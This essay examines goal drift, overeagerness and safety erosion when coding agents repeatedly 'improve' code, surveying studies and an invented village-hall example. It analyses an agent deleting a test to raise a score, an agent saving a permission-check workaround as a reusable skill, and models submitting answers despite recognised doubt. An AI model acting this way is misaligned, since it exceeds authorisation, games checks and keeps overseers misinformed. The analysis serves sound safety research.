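# Goal drift when a code-generating model improves its own code on an open instruction

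## Improvement loops, and what would count as goal drift

Language models that write code can edit the software that runs them. A person can start this process with a single instruction, "make this better", and leave the model to edit and test repeatedly for hours. Goal drift is a lasting shift in the system's behaviour away from the goal the person gave it and towards another goal. Much of what goes wrong in these processes isn't goal drift. The system may do extra work nobody asked for, raise a test score without improving the software, or end up with weaker safety behaviour than it started with. These can all look the same in a list of changed files.

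"Make this better" is an *open instruction* because it doesn't specify what counts as better, what the limits are, or when to stop. This makes drift hard to establish, since there is no clear original goal to compare the model's later behavior against.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers traditionally train a model, freeze its weights and then deploy it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the train-then-infer paradigm.

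A model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so ordinary software around it does that. The software sends the model a prompt and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request such as "run the tests", the software runs them and puts the output into the next prompt. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes this as turning text generation into action. A model run through this cycle many times on one task is an agent.

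The vocabulary for the surrounding program is unsettled. In the narrow usage that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* recommends for training work, the scaffold is what the model works from (its instructions and tools) and the harness is the layer that calls the model and decides when to stop. Products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything that is not the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use "scaffold" for the lot, which is the most convenient sense here. They write an agent at time $t$ as

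$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. The weights and the scaffold together determine what the agent does next, so one changed line in a prompt file can change the agent while every weight stays as it was.

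Ren and colleagues exclude the temporary state of the current task from the pair. This state includes intermediate plans and short-term working memory, and the system usually discards it when the task ends. Odd behaviour that disappears when the session is cleared is a different finding from odd behaviour that the agent has written into a file.

### Once round the loop

In an invented example, a volunteer maintains a small web application for booking a village hall. She gives a coding agent access to the code and types "improve this app".

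The agent has to turn that instruction into specific changes, and faster pages, tidier code, fewer bugs and a new calendar view would all qualify. Its choice depends on what the model learned in training and what the agent finds in the code. In this case, it finds that the app's forty automated tests take ninety seconds to run and that one of them accounts for seventy of those seconds, so it deletes that test. The test is slow because it simulates a crowd of people trying to book the same evening and checks that only one of them succeeds.

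The next step is evaluation, in which a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person judges the edit. Here the agent runs the remaining thirty-nine tests, which pass in twenty seconds. In the retention step that follows, the change goes into the codebase, and the next round starts from an app without the deleted test. Unless the agent reads the version history, it will find no sign that anyone cared about simultaneous bookings.

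Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, put a round of this kind into three operations. An updater generates candidate changes from the current state of the system and its recent experience, an evaluator guides the selection of one candidate, and a commit step produces the next state:

$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

where $\Delta_t^{\star}$ is the selected change. They are explicit that nothing in this assumes an accepted change improves either capability or safety. Acceptance means only that the change got through the selection. Their notation also has no separate place for the instruction or for the agent's reading of it. Both sit inside the updater, and under an open instruction a good deal happens there.

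Some loops have no real evaluation step. If the volunteer types "improve it" every evening and accepts whatever comes back, no edits are kept or rejected based on a score. Such a loop can still go wrong, but not through gaming a score.

### What the agent can edit

In the village hall case, the agent edits another program, the app. Only the app changes from round to round, so any cumulative effect is in the app.

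An agent is self-modifying when it edits its own scaffold, such as the code that defines its tools or the workflow that determines when it runs tests. Each round's edits therefore change the agent that makes the next round's edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code of its own coding agent.

*Instructions and memory* are also part of the scaffold, but because they are text, a reviewer who looks only at program code will miss changes to them. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent can then use the skill in later tasks, long after the original problem has gone.

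Changing the *weights* requires training, which Ren and colleagues describe as slow and expensive, with stable and global effects. They describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. An agent can contribute to its own retraining, for instance by generating the data, but a separate procedure typically applies the update, and nobody can read the new weights line by line as they would a code change.

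A claim that a model "improves its own code" nearly always refers to the scaffold, with the weights frozen. Frozen weights keep whatever dispositions training gave them, though the revised scaffold may bring out different ones. That can matter a great deal, but it is not the same as a model rewriting its own values. For example, an agent whose prompt has lost the line about asking permission is in practice a different agent, even though its weights are the same.

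Gong and colleagues also sort improvement by how far its effects reach. Local improvement changes behaviour only within one episode. Persistent adaptation carries changes into later interactions. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. An agent that edits its scaffold has made a persistent change, which is also recursive if it affects those procedures.

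The agent may also be able to change how its work is evaluated. An app's tests are usually in the same folder as the app, so an agent with permission to edit the app can edit the tests used to evaluate its changes. The deleted slow test is a small example of this.

### Three senses of "goal"

"The agent's goal" can mean the written instruction, the score used to decide which changes to keep (which the instruction may not mention), or the dispositions the model acquired in training, such as a habit of getting test suites to pass quickly. None of these is guaranteed to match what the volunteer wants, which is for the hall never to be double-booked.

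According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers distinguished between an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). In these terms, an open instruction gives an ideal specification with hardly any design specification.

If the weights are frozen and the agent can change neither its instruction nor its evaluator, the goal in all three senses stays fixed for the whole run. The agent's behaviour can still change, because the code, memory and conversation given to the model keep changing. Calling this goal drift is therefore a claim about behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) accept this openly in *Technical Report*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that treating a complex system as if it had goals is justified by the predictions this yields, and they make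 no claim about what happens inside the model.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

The deletion of the slow test could be an instance of several different failures, or of none.

**Scope expansion**, in which a model pursues the goal it was given by making changes nobody asked for, is the most obvious candidate for goal drift. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call it overeagerness and distinguish it from scheming and sabotage, in which a model acts towards a goal that diverges from the user's. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat it as a problem of authorization, so an agent can be overeager even when it completes its task perfectly. They define an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorize it, "explicitly or implicitly", and it either changes something or reads from a place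 marked in advance as sensitive.

The word "implicitly" is hard to apply, because reasonable people could disagree about whether "improve this app" covers deleting tests. Convincing evidence of scope expansion would be an action that plausibly serves the request but is not on a list of permissions written before the run. Finding that the action was on the list, or that nobody could have met the request without it, would rule out scope expansion.

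There is a mechanical test for necessity. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, undo each block of an agent's patch separately, rerun the task's tests, and count the block as unneeded if they still pass. They treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on true excess, because an edit that the tests do not need may still serve the developer's intent. The method does not grade edits to tests, which are the kind at issue in the village hall case, because the benchmark resets test files before grading. The paper reports those edits separately. In practice someone has to ask the volunteer what she wanted. If she had been complaining about the slow test suite all month, the agent may have done what she wanted, if clumsily.

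**Specification gaming** needs a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the person wants. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies homework to get the answers right. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea formal. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. With $J$ for expected return and $\pi, \pi'$ for any two ways of behaving that are under comparison, that is

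$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \geq J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

The share of tests passed is not a proxy of this kind, because an agent can raise it with an edit that deletes a failing test and also breaks the feature the test covered.

A rising score is evidence of gaming if a held-out test, which the agent can neither see nor edit, stays flat or falls. Gaming is the wrong diagnosis if the held-out test also rises, or if no score influenced which edits survived. A gap between the two scores does not prove gaming, because a loop that tries many candidates and keeps the best scorer will keep some that were merely lucky. Someone therefore has to inspect whether the edit changed the software or the measurement.

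In the village hall case, whether deleting the slow test was gaming depends on what the loop selects for and whether the test was passing. Suppose the loop keeps whatever raises the share of tests passed. If the test was failing, deleting it raised the score from 39 out of 40 to 39 out of 39 without fixing the double-booking bug, which is gaming. If the test was passing, deleting it did not raise the score, so gaming cannot explain the deletion. If the loop instead selects for a short running time, the deletion improved the result a lot in either case. Krakovna and colleagues concede that desirable and undesirable novel solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. An open instruction makes this harder because nobody has written down the intended outcome.

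Goal drift is a change over time, so no single edit can establish it. Arike and colleagues define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original, instruction-specified goal. They measure it in a simulated stock-trading task by comparing a run under pressure with an undisturbed baseline. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit the goal and the agent under pressure puts in 60%, the drift score is 0.2. They also count inaction, such as failing to sell holdings that served only an earlier, temporary goal. The equivalent for a coding agent would be leaving a temporary shortcut in place after the reason for it has gone.

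Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, changed the scoring to reflect the agent's position at each step instead of a running total. An agent that strays and comes back can then return to a score of zero, which suits a definition of drift that requires a *lasting* departure. They also raise ambiguity in the prompt, the rival explanation that matters most here. An agent may be unsure what the person meant, or may read a vague goal in whichever way fits its existing preferences, and both can look like drift.

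Under an open instruction, the investigator has to set a goal to measure drift against, either by stating a clear one at the start or by using the agent's first-round interpretation of the instruction as the baseline. Evidence of drift is behaviour that serves this goal early on and later consistently serves a different one, while the agent can still pursue the original. The claim of drift would fail if the instruction allowed both interpretations, the agent could no longer do the task, the later behaviour was present from the first round, or that behaviour disappeared once someone cleared the session.

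A test deleted in the first round is therefore not drift, because there is nothing yet to drift from. Drift would be more plausible if the volunteer had written that bookings must stay correct, and the agent had spent ten rounds speeding up pages without touching the booking checks, then started removing those checks one after another in round eleven to save time. Even then, it would be worth running a control in which a fresh copy of the original agent gets the code from round eleven and the original instruction. If the fresh copy also removes the checks, the state of the code is enough to explain the behaviour, without any change to what is stored in the agent.

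**Safety erosion** is a fall in refusals, secure coding or other safety behaviour after a change to a system, and it does not depend on any goal having moved. Gong and colleagues describe successive updates that weaken a previously reliable constraint even as task performance improves. They measure the effect of one update by testing both versions with the same evaluator $J^{\star}$ in the same environment $E^{\star}$:

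$$\Delta r = r(S_{t+1}; J^{\star}, E^{\star}) - r(S_t; J^{\star}, E^{\star})$$

where $r$ is the measured risk for one safety property. A positive value, beyond what chance would produce, is the sign of erosion. It is no such sign if the evaluator changed between the two measurements. A failure that turns up for the first time in a late version may also have been there all along, which is a reason to keep old versions and retest them. And as Gong and colleagues point out, the difference alone does not prove that the update caused it.

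The deletion was not safety erosion, however bad it was for the volunteer's app, because the agent is the same as before. If the agent had saved a note to its own memory saying that slow tests can be deleted, there would be two versions to compare. Someone could give both versions the same projects, each with a slow test guarding a login check, and count how often each version deletes the test. If the version with the note deleted it more often, that would be safety erosion, even if both versions still appeared from their behaviour to be trying to improve the app.

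## What a model does when told only to make code better

The volunteer's "improve this app" leaves the choice of edit to her agent.

Training probably accounts for part of the choice. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that a task description lacks something they need. On software tasks, the agents mostly carried on without it, making what the paper calls confident "best guesses" drawn from common patterns. The study inferred where the guesses came from by interpreting failed runs, and did not trace any of them back to training data. The inference is still plausible, because a model knows far more about how software projects usually look than about the one it is working on.

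What a model does also depends on context. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents bug reports with most of the detail removed and, in one setting, nobody to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the codebase at length and tried several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder relied more on what it already knew, and its correct assumptions may have inflated its score. The bug reports came from public GitHub projects, which a model may well have seen in training. A model is much less likely to have seen a village hall's private booking app, so what it finds in the files should matter more.

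A person can also write a disposition into the instructions, such as a preference for small, safe changes. "Improve this app" is still as open, but the agent now has a reason to choose one kind of edit over another.

### Four rounds of "write better code"

In January 2025, the data scientist Max Woolf gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet an open instruction that was about as minimal as possible. He got the idea from a meme in which people kept asking ChatGPT to make a picture "more" of something until it turned cosmic, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for code.

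Woolf wrote a small puzzle himself so that the model could not reproduce a memorised solution. Given a million random integers between 1 and 100,000, the program had to find the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. Claude's first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds on Woolf's laptop. He then sent "write better code" four times, including the whole conversation so far in each prompt.

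In round one, Claude used integer arithmetic instead of a slow conversion of numbers into text, and precomputed every possible digit sum. It also wrapped the functions in a class. The program ran 2.7 times as fast as the original.

In the second round, the model added numpy, a library for fast operations on whole arrays, and split the work between several processes. This version crashed, but after Woolf fixed it by hand, it ran 5.1 times as fast as the original.

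Claude described the round three version as even more sophisticated, but Woolf found no significant algorithmic improvement. The code went back to the slow text conversion and added another class. Its speed fell to 4.1 times that of the original code.

In round four Claude used numba, which compiles Python functions into machine code, and cut the running time to about 6 milliseconds, making the program roughly 100 times faster than the original. Claude also added what it called "enterprise-level features". The program now logged metrics for the monitoring system Prometheus, shut down gracefully if something killed it, and printed its benchmark results in a formatted table. Woolf had wanted a faster algorithm, and he concluded that "better" was far too open-ended.

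The monitoring code is a good candidate for scope expansion. It is poor evidence of goal drift, because the largest speed gain came in the same round and Woolf had never stated a goal that monitoring would violate. Gaming can't explain it either, since no score decided which version was kept. Woolf explains such results by saying that language models tend towards the average of what they have seen, and much professional Python does include logging and classes. The conversation may also have contributed, because from the second request onwards Claude was improving a program that already had a class and some structure, which makes adding more structure a natural next step.

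The wording also matters, because "write better code" implies that the current code isn't good enough and gives the model no way to comply without changing it.

### The same puzzle with "better" spelled out

Woolf then started again with a system prompt, a set of standing rules that the model reads before the conversation. It required "fully optimized" code, defined as code that uses efficient algorithms, runs in parallel where appropriate, follows the language's style conventions and contains nothing beyond what the problem needs. Woolf also used the system prompt to threaten a $100 fine for failure, and added a request to the puzzle that the model plan its optimisations first.

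The first answer was short and ran in 11.2 milliseconds, 59 times as fast as the original, which took 657 milliseconds. With the open instruction, the model had needed all four rounds to beat that speed.

The follow-up message told Claude that its code was still not fully optimised and that it had been fined. Claude's next version computed the digit sums with bit operations, which wrongly added hexadecimal digits instead of decimal ones. For example, 255 is FF in hexadecimal, where F stands for 15, so the new code gave it a digit sum of 30 instead of 12. For a list of a million numbers, the correct answer to the puzzle is nearly always 95,931, but code with this fault would nearly always return 99,735. The new version was also slower than the previous one, at 9.1 times the original speed, probably because each new process had to compile the functions again.

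The fault remained through the next two rounds. In both, Woolf repaired code that would not run, and the repaired programs ran 65 and then 100 times as fast as the original. In the last round he told Claude to fix the digit sums, and the corrected program ran 95 times as fast as the original.

The specified prompt produced a fast program immediately and kept the enterprise features out, but the program did not stay correct. The prompt defined "fully optimized" in terms of speed and brevity and left correctness to the puzzle statement. Each follow-up asked for more optimisation. A test comparing each new version's answer with the first program's would have caught the mistake in the round it appeared.

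This was one early test on a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Woolf ran one puzzle and one conversation per arm, and he changed the rules, the planning step, the fine and the follow-up message all at once, so nobody can say which change made the difference. The experiment is most useful as a clear example of an open instruction producing two kinds of "better", one of which the person did not ask for.

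### Writing the disposition down

A more recent experiment left the task description alone and changed only a paragraph of general advice. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 improve a solver, a program that produces solutions to a given task, over 15 rounds of up to half an hour each. Every round began with the code and notes saved by the last one and no other memory. There were six tasks:

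- drawing a polygon around some points and not others, from a programming contest
- packing circles into a square
- deciding whether two product records describe the same product
- playing the sliding-tile game 2048
- finding formulas that fit data
- playing a hard variant of Tetris

The agents could run a scorer on practice data, which defined what counted as "better." A separate program later scored the saved solvers on held-out tests. The instruction left only the method open: which part to rewrite, whether to replace an algorithm or tune it, and when to leave something alone. The agents edited the solver and their own helper tools. They could not change the scaffold that ran them, and in the main experiment the loop restored their instruction file before each round.

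That file contained a statement of values, and the agent had to choose the one change that "most advances your values". Liang and colleagues based four statements, each about 135 words long, on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in two opposed pairs. They also used two controls. "None" was a single sentence stating that the agent had no inherent values, and the placebo was a passage about evening light, birdsong and weather, similar in length to the four statements. The main experiment had ten runs for each combination of task and statement, 360 in total.

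The comparison uses Cliff's delta. If $X$ is the score of a run with a given statement and $Y$ the score of a run with "none", then

$$\delta = \Pr(X > Y) - \Pr(X < Y).$$

A value of 0 means that neither group tends to beat the other, and +1 means that every run with the statement beats every run without it. The $p$ value is the fraction of 10,000 random shuffles of the labels that produce a difference in means at least as large as the real one. The final held-out scores, pooled over the six tasks, were as follows.

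| Statement | What it asks of the agent | δ against "none" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Prefer a bold rewrite to a safe tweak, and treat nothing as finished | +0.38 | < 0.001 |
| Conservation | Take the smallest well-tested step, and stop once the problem is solved | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Self-enhancement | Beat the standing record, and keep control of the tools behind the score | +0.08 | 0.653 |
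| Self-transcendence | Write code a person can follow, and take only a fair share of the machine | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Placebo | Nothing related to the task | −0.06 | 0.355 |

With ties set aside, a delta of +0.38 means that an openness run beats a run with "none" about 69 times in 100. The delta was +0.58 for openness against conservation and +0.24 for self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The placebo's small, non-significant effect suggests that the content of the statements mattered more than the presence of extra text.

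The results for single tasks are less steady than the pooled figures and deserve less trust. Self-transcendence did well on circle packing (+0.56) and very badly on 2048 (−0.88). On 2048 even the placebo scored significantly below "none", though there is no obvious reason why a paragraph about birdsong should make a game-playing program worse. The single-task table has thirty comparisons with "none", so one or two would fall below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance.

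Openness did well on tasks where a failed experiment does little harm and a new algorithm can bring large gains. Conservation told the agent to keep a working solution and stop, and an agent that follows this advice will gain less from fifteen scheduled rounds of improvement. Conservation might well be better for a booking system that already works, but none of the six tasks resembles that case.

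The statements also changed the code. On the polygon task, openness solvers averaged 1,771 lines, compared with 949 for "none" and 395 for conservation. Every openness solver used a freer search over shapes, while every conservation solver used a simpler column-by-column search. On the two tasks where Liang and colleagues had language models review the final code, the models gave the openness solvers lower marks for maintainability on average. A volunteer who inherits the program might rank the two groups in the opposite order from the scorer.

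In the main version of the 2048 task, the agent could rewrite the whole solver. To test how much the room for choice matters, a second version fixed the search engine and let the agent tune only the engine's settings. The gap between the best and worst group averages was 1.81 standard deviations with the editable solver and 0.70 with the fixed engine. This suggests that a disposition has more influence where the task leaves more open, as one would expect under an instruction like "improve this app". However, the study made this comparison only on 2048, not on the other five tasks.

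The influence also depended on the model. On the polygon task, openness stayed ahead of conservation with the cheaper Claude Sonnet. With Claude Haiku, which is cheaper still, the two averages were close and the solvers barely improved from round to round.

### When the agent may revise its own values

In further runs on the polygon task, Liang and colleagues let the agent modify itself by editing its value statement in every round and carrying the new wording forward. The task, the scorer and the safety rules stayed fixed.

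The gap between the best and worst group averages shrank to about a third of its original size. The openness group's average score fell from 571,927 points to 557,242, and the conservation group's rose from 511,544 to 536,851. Both changes were statistically significant, and no other group's final score changed detectably.

In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the polygon task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. General advice about boldness or caution seems to have turned into something closer to working notes. That could explain the convergence, since agents working on the same problem would write similar notes whatever they had started from. Alternatively, the model may have returned to its own habits once it was free to change the wording. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. Part of the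 movement may also be regression to the mean, because the two groups that moved were the two that had started at the extremes.

Whether this counts as goal drift depends on how the goal is defined. The agents worked on the polygon score throughout, so they did not depart from the task. But an agent that starts with an instruction to be cautious and has lost it after ten rounds of editing has changed in a way its designer may care about a great deal. The final score can't establish such a change, so someone would have to compare the first and last statements and then test whether the agent's choices had changed along with the words.

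Liang and colleagues measured performance and code, not safety. Every group worked under the same rules against weakening tests or leaving the workspace, but the comparison does not show whether any statement made agents more likely to break them. The self-enhancement statement would be worth checking because it tells the agent to "keep control of the machinery that produced" the score, which could encourage unintended behaviour in an agent with wider permissions. Liang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that a higher benchmark score doesn't establish that an agent is safe.

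### Whether agents ask

An agent could avoid much of this guessing by asking what the person means. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether agents do this, and all found that agents left to their own judgment ask too little.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and had GPT-4o shorten them, leaving out much of the detail. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and could answer the agents' questions from the full report. The agents almost never asked questions unless explicitly prompted to. Under a neutral prompt, which told agents they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports, and Claude Haiku 3.5 asked none on 97%.

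Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped only some models. It cut Claude Sonnet 4's misses to 18%, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts. With the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 93% of the reports that were already complete, so a user couldn't tell from its questions whether information was missing. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

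In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested newer models on 300 coding and database tasks from which annotators had removed or obscured three to five necessary facts. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated human questions. A task counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. With full information, the four models passed between 67% and 85% of the software tasks. When they had to judge for themselves whether to ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 9.4%. Guessing fails less often in ordinary work than these figures suggest, because the benchmark kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass without asking. Even on these tasks, the models seldom asked the right questions, and none uncovered even half of the missing facts in the software tasks.

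The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected a gap and built confidently on false assumptions. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures on the database tasks, its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. For an open instruction, the second pattern is almost more awkward than the first, because the doubt in the model's reasoning never reaches the person.

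An agent can also ask too much, so Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of questions that were relevant, recall $R$ is the share of missing facts that the questions uncovered, and

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

An agent scores 14.5% if it uncovers 80% of the gaps by asking many questions, only 8% of which are relevant. When the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for relevant questions, it improved on both measures and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the reluctance to ask is a habit that training can change.

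Other methods take some of the judgment away from the coding model. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a small classifier to decide whether a request is too vague before it reaches the coding model, and a second model to write the questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. In the village hall app, one version might reject a second booking for the same evening while another accepts it, so ClarifyGPT would ask the volunteer which is right. According to *CONTRA* (2026), ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA*'s own method looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. Of the four methods compared, it best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones, and this held for each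 of the four coding agents tested.

The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data on real use, that Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This is weak evidence that the agent asks when it should, because people rarely interrupt it and a count of questions doesn't include the necessary ones it never asked.

Asking questions improves results substantially. In the *Ambig-SWE* tests, requiring questions raised the share of solved issues by up to 74% compared with no interaction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a bigger difference in *SWE-Clar*, where agents built new software from incomplete client requests. They based 100 tasks on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without any contact with the client, 49% after a round of questions, and 75% with the full requirements. The figures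 for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%.

This study instructed the agents to clarify critical details, so the results show how much asking helps, not how often agents would ask without being told to. The client was another language model that had the complete requirements, and a supervising model checked every reply, whereas real clients are vaguer. Even so, when Li and colleagues questioned the agents about requirements the client had fully disclosed, the agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong.

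All of these benchmarks start from a complete specification and hide part of it, so every good question has an answer. The volunteer may have no answer to "what do you mean by better?", and such a general question could just hand the problem back to her. But she can answer a specific question, such as "May I delete the test for simultaneous bookings?", even if she has never thought about what she wants from the app as a whole. Her answer would also give a later investigator something definite to measure drift against.

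But the agent can ask that question only if it has found the test. To see how much this matters, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written description of each database task, without access to the database. The share of missing facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the project files before they finished asking, which helps, but some gaps appear only once the code has started to change, which in an overnight loop may be hours after the volunteer has gone to bed.

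## What builds up when the instruction is repeated

The instruction "improve this app" applies to the result of the two-hundredth round as well as to the original, whereas a request to fix a bug leaves the agent with nothing to do once the bug is gone. Some developers now repeat open instructions on purpose. The June 2026 blog post *the coming loop* describes the growing habit of putting a second loop around a coding agent's own loop, though its author reports little success with it on code that matters to him.

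Each round starts from the previous round's code, but the model has no memory of earlier rounds. Willison's *asking them to write better code*, a comment on Woolf's "write better code" experiment, explains that language models are effectively stateless, so each request amounts to "here is some code, suggest ways to improve it". Anything from earlier rounds that isn't in the code or the conversation is lost.

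The village hall app still prevents double bookings after the test for this is deleted, but a later round could break that protection without a test to catch it.

### A small risk taken many times

Suppose each round has the same probability $p$ of breaking an unguarded property, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and no later round repairs it. The probability that the property survives $n$ rounds is then

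$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ rounds}) = (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the property has a 90% chance of surviving ten rounds, about 50% of surviving 69, and 13% of surviving 200. An app that started with fifty such properties would keep, on average, about seven after 200 rounds.

Both the 1% and the independence of the rounds are assumptions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) allows a rough comparison. It tested 19 models on long series of edits in 52 professional fields, including coding. After 20 interactions, even the strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content, equivalent to a constant loss of about 1.4% per interaction. However, the study describes the errors as sparse but severe, so the actual loss was uneven, and it tested delegated editing rather than an open instruction.

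Independence is the weaker assumption. Some properties depend on code that the agent never changes, while others depend on code it constantly rewrites. If half of the properties face no risk and the other half face a 2% risk per round, the average risk is still 1%, but about 51% of the properties survive 200 rounds instead of 13%. The formula shows that a risk too small to notice in one round can matter a great deal over a long run, but it can't predict what will be left of a particular app.

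### Two hundred rounds on one codebase

In *The highest quality codebase* (December 2025), Gricha describes telling Claude Code up to 200 times to improve the quality of a codebase. The codebase's TypeScript grew from 20,160 lines to 84,185, and the number of tests rose from about 700 to 5,369. The agent neglected the end-to-end tests, which operate the whole app as a user would. The app still worked at the end, with a few new bugs.

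The line count quadrupled, but much of the growth was probably test code rather than the app itself. If the roughly 4,700 new tests averaged ten lines each, which is a guess, they would account for about 47,000 of the 64,000 added lines. The distinction matters because extra product code gives bugs more places to occur, whereas a good test lowers $p$ for whatever it checks. But a test that an agent writes for existing code may only confirm what the code already does, including its mistakes. The neglected end-to-end tests are the kind most likely to catch a fault like double booking, which shows up only when the parts of an app work together.

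The codebase grew by an average of about 320 lines per round over 200 rounds. Someone who reviewed each round separately might have found every addition reasonable and still ended up with a codebase they would never have asked for.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions. The prompt forbade questions, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have asked when to stop, though the studies of clarification suggest it probably wouldn't have. Gricha also adjusted the prompt during the run, so the result doesn't come from one fixed instruction. And because this was a single run designed to go wrong, it can show that this much growth is possible, but not how often it happens.

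On Hacker News, a reader called xnorswap replied to Gricha that Claude is good at specific analysis but "really terrible at open-ended problems". Claude had enthusiastically recommended a library that xnorswap's team had already considered and rejected. Once told the reason, Claude understood the problem and wrote it up. This is one user's experience, but an unattended loop could make the same suggestion in every round, because the reason for rejecting the library wasn't in the code and nobody would be there to supply it.

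### Ten rounds on secure code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten code samples in C and Java that handled security-critical work, such as checking passwords and building database queries. Analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. GPT-4o then revised each sample ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, each time working from its previous output with no human involved between revisions. The prompts asked for speed, new features, better security or just improvement, as in "Make this code better". This produced 40 chains and 400 versions of the code.

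Tools and manual review found 387 distinct vulnerabilities in these versions. Each version averaged 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

One chain under the open instruction started with a database function that used parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the command sent to the database. In round two, GPT-4o simplified the function and removed that protection. By round four it was building queries by joining pieces of text, which can let an attacker insert commands. Later rounds added caching, transactions and a new layer of abstraction to the unprotected code, each with further faults.

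The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the results section doesn't derive it, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from a starting count of zero. Starting at zero also biases the comparison, because the count couldn't fall below zero and so would have risen over time even if the model were as likely to remove vulnerabilities as to add them.

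Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a larger experiment with the same four kinds of prompt. They used 24 programming tasks in Python and Java, which gave 96 ten-round chains with GPT-4o. Semgrep, which scans code for known vulnerability patterns, detected more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains.

| What the prompt asked for | Shukla and colleagues: vulnerabilities (critical ones) | Chen and colleagues: chains that got worse |
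|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 (29) | 52.8% |
| Speed | 124 (37) | 38.2% |
| Improvement in general | 67 (14) | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 (7) | 28.6% |

The percentages in the last column are best treated as approximate. Each prompt should account for 24 of the 96 chains, but none of the four percentages works out to a whole number of chains, and they average 41.0% rather than 43.7%.

In both studies, the open instruction did less damage than a request for features. A feature request requires new code, while an open instruction can also lead the model to tidy existing code. It is less clear whether the amount of change causes the damage. Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities increased with the complexity of the code. Chen and colleagues found only weak correlations, between 0.07 and 0.16, between the number of lines changed and degradation.

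In the experiment by Shukla and colleagues, 27% of the rounds that asked GPT-4o to improve security did so on balance, and most of these were among the first three rounds. In later rounds, GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, or added layers of encryption and validation that did not fit together properly. A model that is repeatedly asked to strengthen code that is already secure will keep changing it, and each change can introduce a fault.

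### Later models

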